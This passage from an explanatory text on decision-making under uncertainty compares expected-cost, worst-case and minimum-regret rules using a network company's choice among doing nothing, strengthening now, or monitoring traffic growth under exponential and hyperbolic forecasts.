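Millner notes that some decision theorists would use expected utility only when people know the probabilities, and other rules when they don't. One such rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. Another is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action for the curve that proves right.

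Suppose the network company has a third option, which is to spend $1 million on monitoring and strengthen the network only if traffic growth reaches 50% a year. The work would then be hurried and cost $15 million. On every hyperbolic path in the example, growth reaches 50% exactly five years before the blow-up, and traffic passes 1,000 between 3.9 and 4.5 years later. On the exponential path, growth stays at 25%, so the company never pays for the work. The table gives the average cost in millions of dollars.

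| Action | Exponential curve is right | Hyperbolic curve is right |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 294 |
| Strengthen now | 10 | 10 |
| Monitor, and strengthen if growth reaches 50% | 1 | 16 |

Monitoring has the lowest average cost for any weight on the hyperbolic curve between 0.4% and 60%, so forecasters whose weights differ a hundredfold can agree on it. It also has the smallest maximum regret, $6 million. Under the worst-case rule, strengthening now is the best choice because it costs at most $10 million, while monitoring could cost $16 million. This would be true even if the hyperbolic curve had a weight of one in a billion.

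Neither alternative rule uses the weights, but both depend on which curves are on the list. If someone adds a curve on which traffic jumps to 1,000 next month, monitoring fails and both rules favour strengthening now, however far-fetched the new curve is. The company still has to judge which curves are plausible enough to include.

Monitoring also works only if the warning comes early enough. If the work takes five years, the company has to start when growth reaches 40%. That is closer to the 25% expected on the exponential path, so a costly false alarm is more likely. If the work takes too long for any reliable warning to come in time, the company has to choose between strengthening now and doing nothing, and the break-even weight is 3.4% again.
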